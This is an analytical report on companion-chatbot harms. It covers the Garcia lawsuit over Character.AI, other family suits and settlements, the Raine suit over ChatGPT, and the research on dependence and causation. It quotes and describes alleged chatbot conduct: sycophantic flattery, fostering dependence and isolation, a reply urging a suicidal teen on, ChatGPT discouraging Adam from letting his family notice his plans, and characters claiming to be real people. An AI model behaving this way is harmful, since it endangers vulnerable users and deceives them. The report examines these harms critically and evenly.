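# Harms from companion chatbot relationships: what transcripts, lawsuits and studies show

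## Companion chatbots, the harms reported, and what it takes to show cause

A companion chatbot is a computer program that people build or use for an ongoing relationship with a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Users may talk to one every day for months, and many describe it as a friend or partner. Some users, or their families, say the relationship led to dependence, isolation, delusion, self-harm or death. The suicides of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, who had used ChatGPT, brought these claims to wide public attention and into court.

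It is fairly easy to show that a conversation was disturbing if somebody kept a record of it, but much harder to show that the conversation caused what happened next. Most of the serious disagreement is about cause.

### How the product works

Modern companion chatbots run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the models further on people's ratings of their answers, which makes them more useful and more pleasant to talk to. Because people often rate agreement highly, this training also tends to produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating users even when that isn't warranted.

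The model stores nothing between messages. When a user writes, the company's software puts together one long text for the model to continue. The text starts with instructions, usually hidden from the user, that describe a character. These are followed by stored notes about the user (a sister's name, last week's exam) and the most recent part of the conversation. The model then writes the character's next line. According to *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), Character.AI users can create a character by giving it a name, a personality and guidelines for its behaviour, or pick one that somebody else has made, such as a romantic partner or a therapist.

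The stored notes contribute a lot to the feeling of a mutual relationship. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged likely to come from teenagers. They trace this feeling to replies that fit the user's last message, continuity from one chat to the next, and a recognisable personality. Users who knew that the companion was artificial still wrote of guilt, obligation and grief.

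A companion chatbot's model runs inside an ordinary consumer app, with accounts, notifications, subscriptions and sometimes advertising, and the app's owner has reason to want people back. Character.AI took in $5.3 million in August 2026, close to half of it from advertisements, according to the chief executive's sworn declaration in bankruptcy court, reported by Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that rewarding time spent and return visits pushes companies towards flattering replies, and that some companion apps manipulate users who try to leave. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that chatbot providers often deny optimising for time spent. Revenue figures are evidence of a motive, but establishing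 what a company trained its model to do requires its internal records.

### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Character.AI, Replika and Chai are dedicated apps whose main product is a continuing character. ChatGPT and Gemini are general assistants that their makers sell for many tasks. Rijo (2026) gives a simple account of the difference in *Explaining companion chatbot*: an assistant answers a question and the session closes, while a companion carries the relationship forward.

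Shi and colleagues think people usually come to AI for emotional support by way of other tasks. Someone might ask an assistant for help with a tense email, complain about the colleague, find the reply comforting and come back the next night to talk. On dedicated companion apps, too, people's stated purpose can be a poor guide to how they see the chatbot. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults on Character.AI for their 2025 paper. While 11.8% named companionship as their main purpose, 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner".

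User counts come mostly from the companies and do not all measure the same thing. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) put the combined users of services such as Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI in the hundreds of millions. Replika's maker reported more than 40 million users in 2025, which may include inactive ones. Character.AI's sworn figure from October 2026 is about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of about two hours a day on the platform. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* had earlier reported 20 million users and 80 minutes a day. Between the two reports, the company barred under-18s from open-ended chats. If casual users also left, the average time would rise even if no one chatted longer.

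The general assistants have far more users. OpenAI says ChatGPT has over 1.2 billion a week, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relayed the figure from Bloomberg in December 2026. In a company study covered by Euronews (2025), just under 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues, but that figure doesn't show how many people sent them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 4% of US adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice.

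Character.AI's pending sale matters for the evidence because the company holds the chats. It announced a bankruptcy filing in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that intends to keep the platform running, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December. The buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18s. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to state attorneys general, the chats come from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

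### The harms, with invented examples

A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot when they rely on it for comfort, find it hard to cut back, and let it crowd out other things. Suppose a woman writes at one in the morning that she tried to stay off the app and lasted an hour. The character answers, "I hate it when you go. Promise you won't do that again?" Affection or heavy use alone would not count. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, classify reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy, and they assess harm separately. They found at least one such behaviour in 63.2% of 114 conversations from Character.AI and Replika, and visible harm in 10.5%.

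Isolation means withdrawal from family, friends or activities during the period of chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused it. For example, a boy might write that his friends have invited him to a match but he would rather stay in, and the chatbot might reply, "Good. They never understood you like I do." The reply encourages him to withdraw, but his friends, parents and school would know whether he did.

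Crisis mishandling is a chatbot's failure to respond safely when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, abuse, psychosis or an intent to harm others. For example, a user writes, "I don't want to be alive any more," and the character continues its romantic role-play, replying, "Don't be sad, my prince. Dance with me." The reply fails because it doesn't ask whether he is safe or direct him to a person or crisis line, even though it doesn't encourage suicide. A transcript, the stored record of the messages, can establish this failure even if nobody was harmed.

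A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user and a chatbot build and reinforce a false belief. For example, a man mentions that the same number keeps turning up on his receipts, and the chatbot answers, "Most people would never notice that." Three weeks later he writes that his brother thinks he is ill, and it answers, "They said that about every great discoverer." The first reply seems mildly polite, and a reviewer who scored messages one at a time would probably pass it. Moore and colleagues use the term "AI delusions" rather than the popular phrase "AI psychosis" because psychosis is a broader clinical condition that can include hallucinations and disorganised thought.

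### Three claims that run together

To establish that a chatbot caused harm, one must show that it said something harmful, that the harm followed, and that the harm would not have happened otherwise. Readers of a disturbing transcript tend to assume the third claim, which the transcript cannot prove.

A complete and authentic transcript can establish what the chatbot said, and medical, school or police records can establish what happened to the person and when. The claim that the chatbot caused the harm also depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody observed. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026), for instance, alleges in a complaint that Character.AI encourages suicide, self-injury and isolation. A complaint opens a lawsuit and states the plaintiff's case before any court has tested it. Even if this allegation were proved, it would not show whether a particular child would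 have been safe without the product.

Harm also depends on the comparison being made. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines it as being worse off than with no companion, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. By this definition, a companion can harm a lonely man even if he is better off with it than with nothing, because he would have done better still with one that encouraged him to ring his sister. The paper also maps how causes such as optimising for engagement could produce traits in the chatbot that lead to harms, and presents these links as hypotheses for others to test.

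### Where causal claims go wrong

General causation is whether a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it did so in a particular person. Dana, an invented student, talks to a companion app for three hours a night through the winter, stops seeing her friends and leaves university in the spring. Even if such use can make students leave university, it may not have made Dana leave, since she might have decided to go before she installed the app.

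Now suppose Dana had been depressed since the summer. Depression could lead her both to withdraw from her friends and to use the app heavily, so the two would occur together even if the app had no effect. This is called confounding, where a third factor causes both the chatbot use and the harm. Researchers try to account for it by comparing users with equally depressed people who do not use the app, but this works only to the extent that they have measured depression accurately.

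Causation may also run the other way: someone may download the app because her friends have drifted away and she is lonely. There is good reason to take this possibility seriously. In the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a broad measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, more use did predict more loneliness. Both directions may be real, though Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory.

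Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained use was associated with less in-person contact and lower well-being. But they measured later chatbot use, in-person contact and later well-being in the same follow-up survey, so even with a year between surveys, the study doesn't establish which changed first.

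Dana's story reaches a newspaper because it ended badly, while the student down the corridor who used the same app and was fine does not make the news. This distortion, called selection, arises when the cases people see are not typical of all users. Moore and colleagues studied the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and excluded logs without signs of delusion, so their material can show what happens during a spiral but not how often spirals happen. Selection can also distort surveys, less visibly, when participants drop out. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in the year-long Character.AI study answered the second time, and the result would shift if those doing worst (or best) were more likely to drop out.

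The base rate also matters, meaning how often the harm occurs in comparable people regardless of chatbot use. Dana's departure is weak evidence against the app if many depressed first-year students leave university anyway, and stronger evidence if hardly any do. These products have so many users that some will have a breakdown or die by suicide in any given month even if the chatbots play no part, so a count of cases alone proves very little.

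Depression may explain part of Dana's withdrawal, but it may also have made her more vulnerable to harm from the app. A prior illness is a reason to look for a better comparison, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot was harmless.

### The words and the product around them

Some of the alleged harm comes from what the model writes. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), a study of 35,390 conversation excerpts, classifies the chatbot's role as perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler. Other alleged harm comes from how the product works, such as when an age check lets a twelve-year-old into an adult romance, a suicidal message triggers no alert to a parent or a human reviewer, or a midnight notification brings back someone who had put the phone down. The same dialogue may have no effect on an adult in a role-play but a considerable effect on a child whom the age check let through.

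Character.AI changed its product in late 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company ended open-ended chats for under-18s, with a shrinking daily time limit before the ban took effect, and introduced a system for estimating users' ages. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several plaintiffs, welcomed the step but objected that it left in place the design features that foster dependence in both teenagers and adults. She also said that suddenly cutting off dependent teenagers might hurt them.

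The words can't be separated cleanly from the product, because the persona and the memory are design decisions that change what the model writes. The distinction still helps investigators decide where to look. A transcript preserves the words, but it will rarely show which notification drew the user back, whether a safety system flagged a message, or what the staff knew. Those facts are in company records, which plaintiffs get through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data.

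Experiments come closest to showing general causation, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. But an experiment shows only the effects of what differs between its groups. In the four-week randomised trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one caused either change. Something else, such as the season, might explain both.

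| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer in principle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | What does the plaintiff say happened, and by what route? | Whether it is true |
| Discovery documents and court findings | What did the company know and decide? What did the court find proved? | How common the harm is |
| Official inquiry | What did the authority find in the records it obtained? | Often, the cause in any one person |
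| Transcript | What did user and chatbot write, and in what order? | Life off the screen; what would have happened otherwise |
| One-off survey | How common is the use, and how do users differ from other people? | Which came first |
| Repeated survey | Which change tends to come first? | Confounders that nobody measured |
| Large sample of conversations | How often does a kind of exchange occur among the people sampled? | What became of them; people outside the sample |
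| Journalism and personal accounts | Did this happen to someone, and how did it look to those involved? | Frequency and cause |
| Clinical case report | What did clinicians observe, and which other explanations did they check? | Whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway |
| Test account | Will the product give this reply to this kind of user? | How often real users meet it, and with what effect |
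| Randomised experiment | Does this use change the average outcome, against the trial's own comparison group? | Rare, severe harms; any single case |
| Sudden product change | Did users' outcomes shift when the product did? | Anything else that changed at the same time |

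## The family lawsuits against Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company that runs Character.AI, in federal court in Orlando, Florida, on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at 14. She also sued Google and the company's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start the company and later returned. A judge let most of her case proceed in May 2025, and the parties settled before trial in January 2026. Public court records detail Garcia's allegations and the claims the judge let her pursue, but no court has decided why Sewell died.

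### Sewell's last ten months, as his mother alleges them

In her complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), Garcia dates Sewell's first use of the app to 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. She alleges that by May or June he had become withdrawn, was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom, and had quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. From August, according to the complaint, he had serious trouble at school, which cited him six times for lateness because he couldn't wake up and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class.

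She also describes a boy who could not stay away from the app. When his parents took his phone, he tried to sneak it back or looked for an old device instead. Once he borrowed his mother's computer for assigned schoolwork, then used it to create a new email address and a new Character.AI account. In late 2023 he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version with a cash card meant for the school's vending machines.

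Garcia's account of these months mentions no diagnosis from before Sewell started using the app. His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist, who didn't know that he used Character.AI, talked to them about social media addiction and advised less social media. Garcia alleges that the app caused the illness. Because the therapist didn't know about the app, this different explanation isn't strong evidence against her claim, but the therapist also never assessed that claim.

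On 23 February 2024 Sewell got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, and his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that day that he was hurting because he could not stop thinking about "Dany", his name for a chatbot character based on Daenerys Targaryen from the television series *Game of Thrones*. In an earlier, undated entry he had written that he couldn't go a day without her. Garcia learned after his death that he had tried to reach the app on her Kindle and work computer. He found his phone on 28 February, exchanged a few last messages with the character, and died that evening.

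The journal is probably the best evidence of emotional dependence in the complaint, because Sewell wrote it himself, at the time, with no lawsuit in mind. It can't show whether the app made him unhappy or he held on to the app because he was already unhappy. Garcia's timeline fits her explanation, since his decline follows the download by a few weeks. But she gives the download date "on information and belief", which means she believes it but doesn't know it first-hand. Comparing timestamps from his account with dated school records could have shown whether the app use or the decline came first.

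### The messages in the complaint

Garcia's lawyers reproduced screenshots of Sewell's conversations with several characters and attached a full transcript of one conversation with the Daenerys character. Many of the excerpts are romantic or sexual, including one with a character playing a teacher. Garcia alleges Sewell had mentioned his age in his chats. In another excerpt, the Daenerys character asks him to stay faithful to her and ignore other women's romantic interest. Parents would probably worry that a real girlfriend who asked this of a lonely boy was cutting him off from other people.

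Other excerpts concern suicide. Garcia alleges that after Sewell told the Daenerys character about suicidal thoughts, it repeatedly brought up the subject. It asked whether he had a plan. When he answered that he was considering something but had doubts, it replied, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." If that reply is authentic and unedited, the reply alone shows that the chatbot mishandled a crisis, whatever effect it had on him.

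The last exchange is harder to interpret. Sewell promised to come home to the character, and it asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now. It answered, "... please do my sweet king". Garcia alleges that this encouraged him to die, and the messages came moments before his death. But none of these lines mentions death, and a model continuing a love story could write the same reply to a user on his way back from school. The company's records would show whether the model's input included any of his earlier suicidal messages when it wrote that reply.

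The complaint also describes about two hours of tests that Garcia's side ran on the product. A tester created a character instructed never to kiss anyone, and after a few exchanges she kissed the tester. Another character, instructed never to tell stories, told one as soon as asked. These tests suggest that the app did not reliably follow the instructions written for a character, but they are not evidence of what it wrote to Sewell.

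### How the defendants answered

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output is speech that users have a right to receive. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, an analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the motion's claim that courts had "consistently" dismissed such cases against media and technology companies, even when they involved a minor's suicide. The defendants also argued that product liability law doesn't apply to Character.AI because it is a service, and that they had no special relationship with Sewell that would oblige them to protect him. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

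Outside court, Character.AI said it cared deeply about users' safety, according to a report published by the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University. The company's lawyers warned that a ruling against it could have a "chilling effect" on the AI industry.

None of these legal arguments is about whether the allegations about Sewell are true. A defendant who moves to dismiss argues that the plaintiff should lose even if everything she alleges is true, so the judge has to assume that it is when ruling on the motion. The judge can therefore dismiss the case or let it go on without establishing what happened.

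The assumption also protects plaintiffs who can't yet prove their case because the defendant holds the documents. But the judge accepts only alleged facts, not legal conclusions presented as facts, and those facts must make liability plausible. In Garcia's case, the judge wrote that discovery might disprove the allegation that Google had access to Sewell's data, but she let the claim that depended on it go forward.

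### The order of 20 May 2025

In her 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida decided that the company could rely on its users' free speech rights. She compared the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to argue on behalf of the young men it was forbidden to serve.

She then asked whether the chatbot's output is speech. The defendants had compared it to video game characters and social media posts, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway replied that they had to explain how the output was similar, because resemblance alone was not enough. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she found that the defendants never explained why words strung together by a language model do the same. She drew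 on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its moderation to a language model. Conway concluded that at that stage she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

This left the question open, since she did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected and could have decided differently later if given better arguments. The Free Speech Center's report says she found that users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech, but the order calls that right "purported". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the free-speech advocacy group FIRE, calls her analysis "cursory" and points out that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The criticism has some merit, because the ruling depends more on gaps in the defendants' argument than on any account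 of what a model's output is.

Under Florida law, the maker of a defective product is strictly liable, which means liable without proof of carelessness. This rule covers only products, and courts generally don't count words and ideas as products. One court had refused to do so for the content of *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when an injured person blamed the app's design for distracting a driver. Conway applied the same distinction, holding that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app".

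Garcia had complained of both content and design. The sexual dialogue and the remarks about suicide are content. The design defects she alleged include a failure to check ages, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and characters programmed with human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. The distinction is hard to apply to mannerisms, because when a character types "uhm" to seem nervous, the word is both content and a design choice.

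This approach would also have changed what Garcia had to prove about cause. She would have had to link the harm to a particular defect, such as the lack of an effective age check, rather than just show that the conversations harmed Sewell. According to the complaint, the app was rated suitable for children 12 and over until about July 2024. Even a perfect age check enforcing that rating would have let in a 14-year-old, so Garcia would also have had to show that the age limit should have been higher.

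| Claim or issue | Ruling | Judge Conway's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Went ahead, for design defects only | The alleged defects in the app made the harmful conversations possible |
| Negligence | Went ahead | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Negligence based on breaking a Florida law against sexual conduct shown to minors online | Went ahead | Neither side properly argued whether the chats counted as simulated sexual activity |
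| Failure to warn | Went ahead | Garcia alleges that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive trade practices | Went ahead | Garcia alleges that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed Daenerys was |
| Unjust enrichment | Went ahead | Garcia alleges that the defendants gained Sewell's fees and data, and he may not have received fair value for them |
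| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, with no chance to amend | The alleged conduct was not "outrageous" in the legal sense and was not aimed at Garcia |
| Google's responsibility | Went ahead | Garcia alleges that Google supplied technology and computing power and knew of the dangers |
| Court's power over the founders | Left open | Garcia could gather evidence on the point for 90 days |

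For this claim, Florida law typically requires outrageous conduct to involve offensive physical contact, and a parent usually has to be the target or be present when it happens. Conway dismissed the claim because she found that Garcia's allegations met neither condition, not because she found the conversations harmless.

In her deceptive-practices claim, Garcia alleged that Sewell talked to a character presented as a licensed therapist, but Conway noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that he believed it was licensed. What he believed about Daenerys is also uncertain. He wrote to the characters under invented names such as Aegon and Daenero, which suggests that he knew he was playing a role at least some of the time. His beliefs matter more to a claim of deception than to the question of dependence, since Namvarpour and colleagues found that users can grieve over a companion they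 know is artificial.

The order shows only that Garcia had alleged a causal link well enough for her case to continue. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his technology law blog, Goldman predicted that the order would bring more lawsuits but warned that such early wins might give plaintiffs false hope about the outcome.

### The Texas, Colorado and New York families

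In *A.F. v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), filed in federal court in Texas on 9 December 2024, two parents sued on behalf of two children, J.F. and B.R. They named the same defendants as Garcia and made similar claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. A headline from the legal news service Law360, listed on its case page *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* (2024), reported the allegation that Character.AI encouraged a child to kill his parents. Unlike Garcia's case, which is about a boy who harmed himself, this allegation concerns danger to other people.

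The Texas plaintiffs sued on behalf of living children, which could have produced better evidence. A living child can say what he believed about the character and why he kept going back. Clinicians can examine him, ask what was wrong before he downloaded the app, and see whether he improves after he stops using it. Improvement would not prove that the app had harmed him, since treatment or time might explain it, but clinicians cannot make this comparison for a child who has died.

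The Colorado suit, over the death of a girl named Juliana Peralta, followed on 15 September 2025, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025). A New York family's case was among those that later settled. In its summary of the settlements, Law360 described suits over injuries to underage users, including two teenagers' suicides.

The cases concern minors, and in Florida and Texas the families blamed the product's design as well as the chatbot's messages. The families' claims are not independent confirmation of one another, because the same lawyer, Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, represented the plaintiffs in all five of the cases that settled in January 2026. A law firm with a theory of how a product harms children will look for clients whose stories fit it, and will tell those stories in similar terms. The cover of the Texas complaint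 carries the case number of Garcia's Florida suit, apparently left over from an earlier draft.

The underlying transcripts could still corroborate one another. If characters made sexual advances to several children who had given their ages, in separate accounts and different states, that would suggest a fault in the product rather than one strange conversation. Checking this would require comparing the full logs. Selection also affects the number of lawsuits, since families who saw no harm had no reason to sue, and some whose children were harmed may never have found the chats.

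Garcia (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that companies had deliberately designed chatbots to hook children, with human mannerisms, constant validation, and a memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". She can speak with authority about how her son changed, but she has no inside knowledge of what the companies intended. Her written testimony cites her own amended complaint, so it repeats the allegation about intent without adding support for it.

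### The settlements of January 2026

A filing in Garcia's case on 7 January 2026 disclosed that she had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. KEYT, a California television station, reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, and Character.AI declined to comment. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the agreement as "in principle".

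The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement, or to reopen the case if they had good cause. The defendants had asked for a dismissal a year earlier, but this one followed from the parties' agreement and involved no judgment about who was right. The settlement was still pending in late February, when the judge ordered an Orlando law firm to document its claim to a share of the money, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

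A settlement is weak evidence about what happened. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because it wants to avoid an expensive trial and weeks of news coverage of a dead child's messages. A family may accept because they want the money or can't face years of questions about their son. A very large or very small payment might hint at how each side rated its chances, but we can't infer even that without knowing the terms.

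### What a trial could have tested

A trial would have made both sides support their claims with evidence. Garcia's lawyers wrote that they expected discovery to show that the company had misrepresented the app's safety to reach young users, but no trial tested this. Jurors could have seen what the founders knew about the risks, whether any safety system had flagged Sewell's messages, and which emails the company had sent him. The therapist could have said whether knowing about the app would have changed the diagnosis. Lawyers could have cross-examined each side's experts on whether Sewell would have become ill anyway.

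At trial, jurors would have heard the defendants' account of the facts, which is missing from the complaint. An appeal might also have settled whether chatbot output is speech. A verdict would not have given scientific certainty, because jurors in a civil case generally decide what is more likely than not, and these jurors would have been deciding about one boy. The settlements don't bind state governments, so suits such as the one the Kentucky Attorney General filed on 8 January 2026 may still produce some of the evidence that a trial would have.

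Until then, anyone relying on the complaint has to judge each allegation by what supports it. Lawyers in federal court must certify that their factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after investigation, so a complaint is more than rumour. Where Garcia quotes the journal or the police report, someone could check the document. She herself witnessed her son's withdrawal from the family and his attempts to get his phone back. She often makes her claims about Google's contribution and Character.AI's intentions on information and belief, and the evidence for many of them would have had to come from the defendants.

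The quoted messages are good evidence that the app could produce such replies, but Garcia's lawyers chose them to support her case. They can't show how often Sewell received replies like these, or how many times a character told him to get help. One excerpt in the judge's order begins with Sewell saying, "I won't. Just for you, Dany." He then says that he will keep living, and asks the character not to hurt herself "either". The excerpt omits the message he was answering, but his reply suggests that the character had just asked him not to hurt himself. That would complicate the picture of a chatbot that only pushed him towards death, though the character might equally have tied his reason for living to itself.

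Users of Character.AI could rewrite a character's replies, which the app then marked as "edited". Garcia's lawyers acknowledged that this label appears in some of Sewell's conversations and that they could not tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful. They believed the company would have the originals. The one complete transcript they attached is better evidence than the screenshots because it shows what came before and after each line, but it is a single conversation from more than ten months of use.

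## Lawsuits over ChatGPT and Gemini used as confidants

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. Megan Garcia's lawyers worked mostly from screenshots of her son's chats, but the Raines' lawyers have the data from Adam's ChatGPT account, and OpenAI has the same messages. Both sides cite them as proof of whether ChatGPT led Adam towards his death, which the family alleges and OpenAI denies.

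### From homework help to confidant

In their *Complaint* (2025), the Raines describe a boy who began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for schoolwork. He asked about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and in October about California's rules for new drivers. Late that autumn he asked why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad, and wrote that his dog and grandmother had recently died. In December he wrote that it calmed him to know he could take his own life if something went terribly wrong. ChatGPT answered that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch".

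If the quotations are accurate, Adam came to use ChatGPT as a companion. When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam chose to show. The reply ended, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend."

In another exchange, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and said, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This bears more directly on cause than most of what the family quotes, because Adam had named a step that might have brought his parents in, and the chatbot advised against it. But the family's lawyers left out some text between ChatGPT's request and the next sentence. The exchange would read quite differently if the missing text urged him to wake his mother.

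The Raines also allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with Adam for months and commented on his preparations a few hours before he died.

### The family's numbers

In their later *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines say that over the whole period Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also say that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for signs of self-harm, violence or sexual content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of those above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. By March Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

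The count of 1,275 may mean that ChatGPT kept returning to the subject of suicide. But unless the lawyers excluded replies that recommend the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which contain the word "suicide", their total includes some of the referrals to help that OpenAI cites in its defence. ChatGPT also tends to write much longer messages than its users do, so it will use almost any word more often.

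The flags are better evidence because they suggest that software could recognise the danger. The family alleges that OpenAI's system produced the scores in real time. But OpenAI also lets outside developers use its moderation tool, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it after his death. In that case the scores would show only what the company could have detected, and the family would need discovery to establish what its system flagged at the time.

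The last photograph Adam sent, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. That score supports the family's claim that the system was defective but, at least for that photograph, weakens their claim that OpenAI detected the crisis and put engagement first.

The Raines also blame two changes to OpenAI's published rules for its models. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. According to the family, Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

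Adam started using ChatGPT after the first change, so his chats can't show how he would have fared under the old rule. The second change came while he was using it, but he was getting worse over the same weeks, and a boy who is getting worse may write more whatever the rules are. OpenAI could test the change's effect by comparing large numbers of users who wrote about suicide before and after it. The family also describes the rules differently in another passage, where they write that OpenAI told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests and offer crisis resources, and that the trouble came from a further instruction to "assume best intentions".

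The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book. This is a fair argument about what the company could build, but it is unclear whether a refusal would have protected Adam, who might have turned to his family or to another website.

They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was describing an update it released in late April 2025, after Adam had died. The admission shows that the company could release a sycophantic model, but it isn't about the version Adam talked to.

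### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

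According to the family's own filing, Adam wrote on 10 April, the day before he died, that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. If so, ChatGPT can't have started his suicidal thinking, but it could still have deepened it or made him more likely to act. Such a long illness would also have led a careful listener to take him more seriously.

OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use", according to a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI's terms of use forbade users to ask for advice about self-harm and told them not to treat the output as their only source of truth. The terms may matter to liability, but they have little to do with what caused the harm, since accepting them doesn't change how a reply affects a boy. It is also hard to call asking for self-harm advice unforeseeable,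 because the company had already prohibited it.

Nobody seems to dispute that ChatGPT often referred Adam to help. The Raines acknowledge in their first complaint that it sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources", and according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Adam's father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chats. The parties disagree about how much those messages matter, given that other replies discussed methods. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the family, told PolitiFact that OpenAI's attempt to shift liability was disingenuous and that ChatGPT gave Adam "a last pep talk".

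### What the full log could settle

The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions by ChatGPT of one method in account data from the family's lawyers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure of "more than 100" may be higher because it counts referrals rather than warnings. PolitiFact reports that the figure covers referrals to crisis resources and to "trusted individuals", so a reply suggesting that Adam talk to a relative would probably count even if it contained no warning.

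These totals don't show when the referrals came. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). If a hundred referrals came in the winter and few in April, that would fit this weakness and help the family's case. Referrals that continued steadily to the end would help OpenAI's defense, though less so if each one came with the information Adam had asked for.

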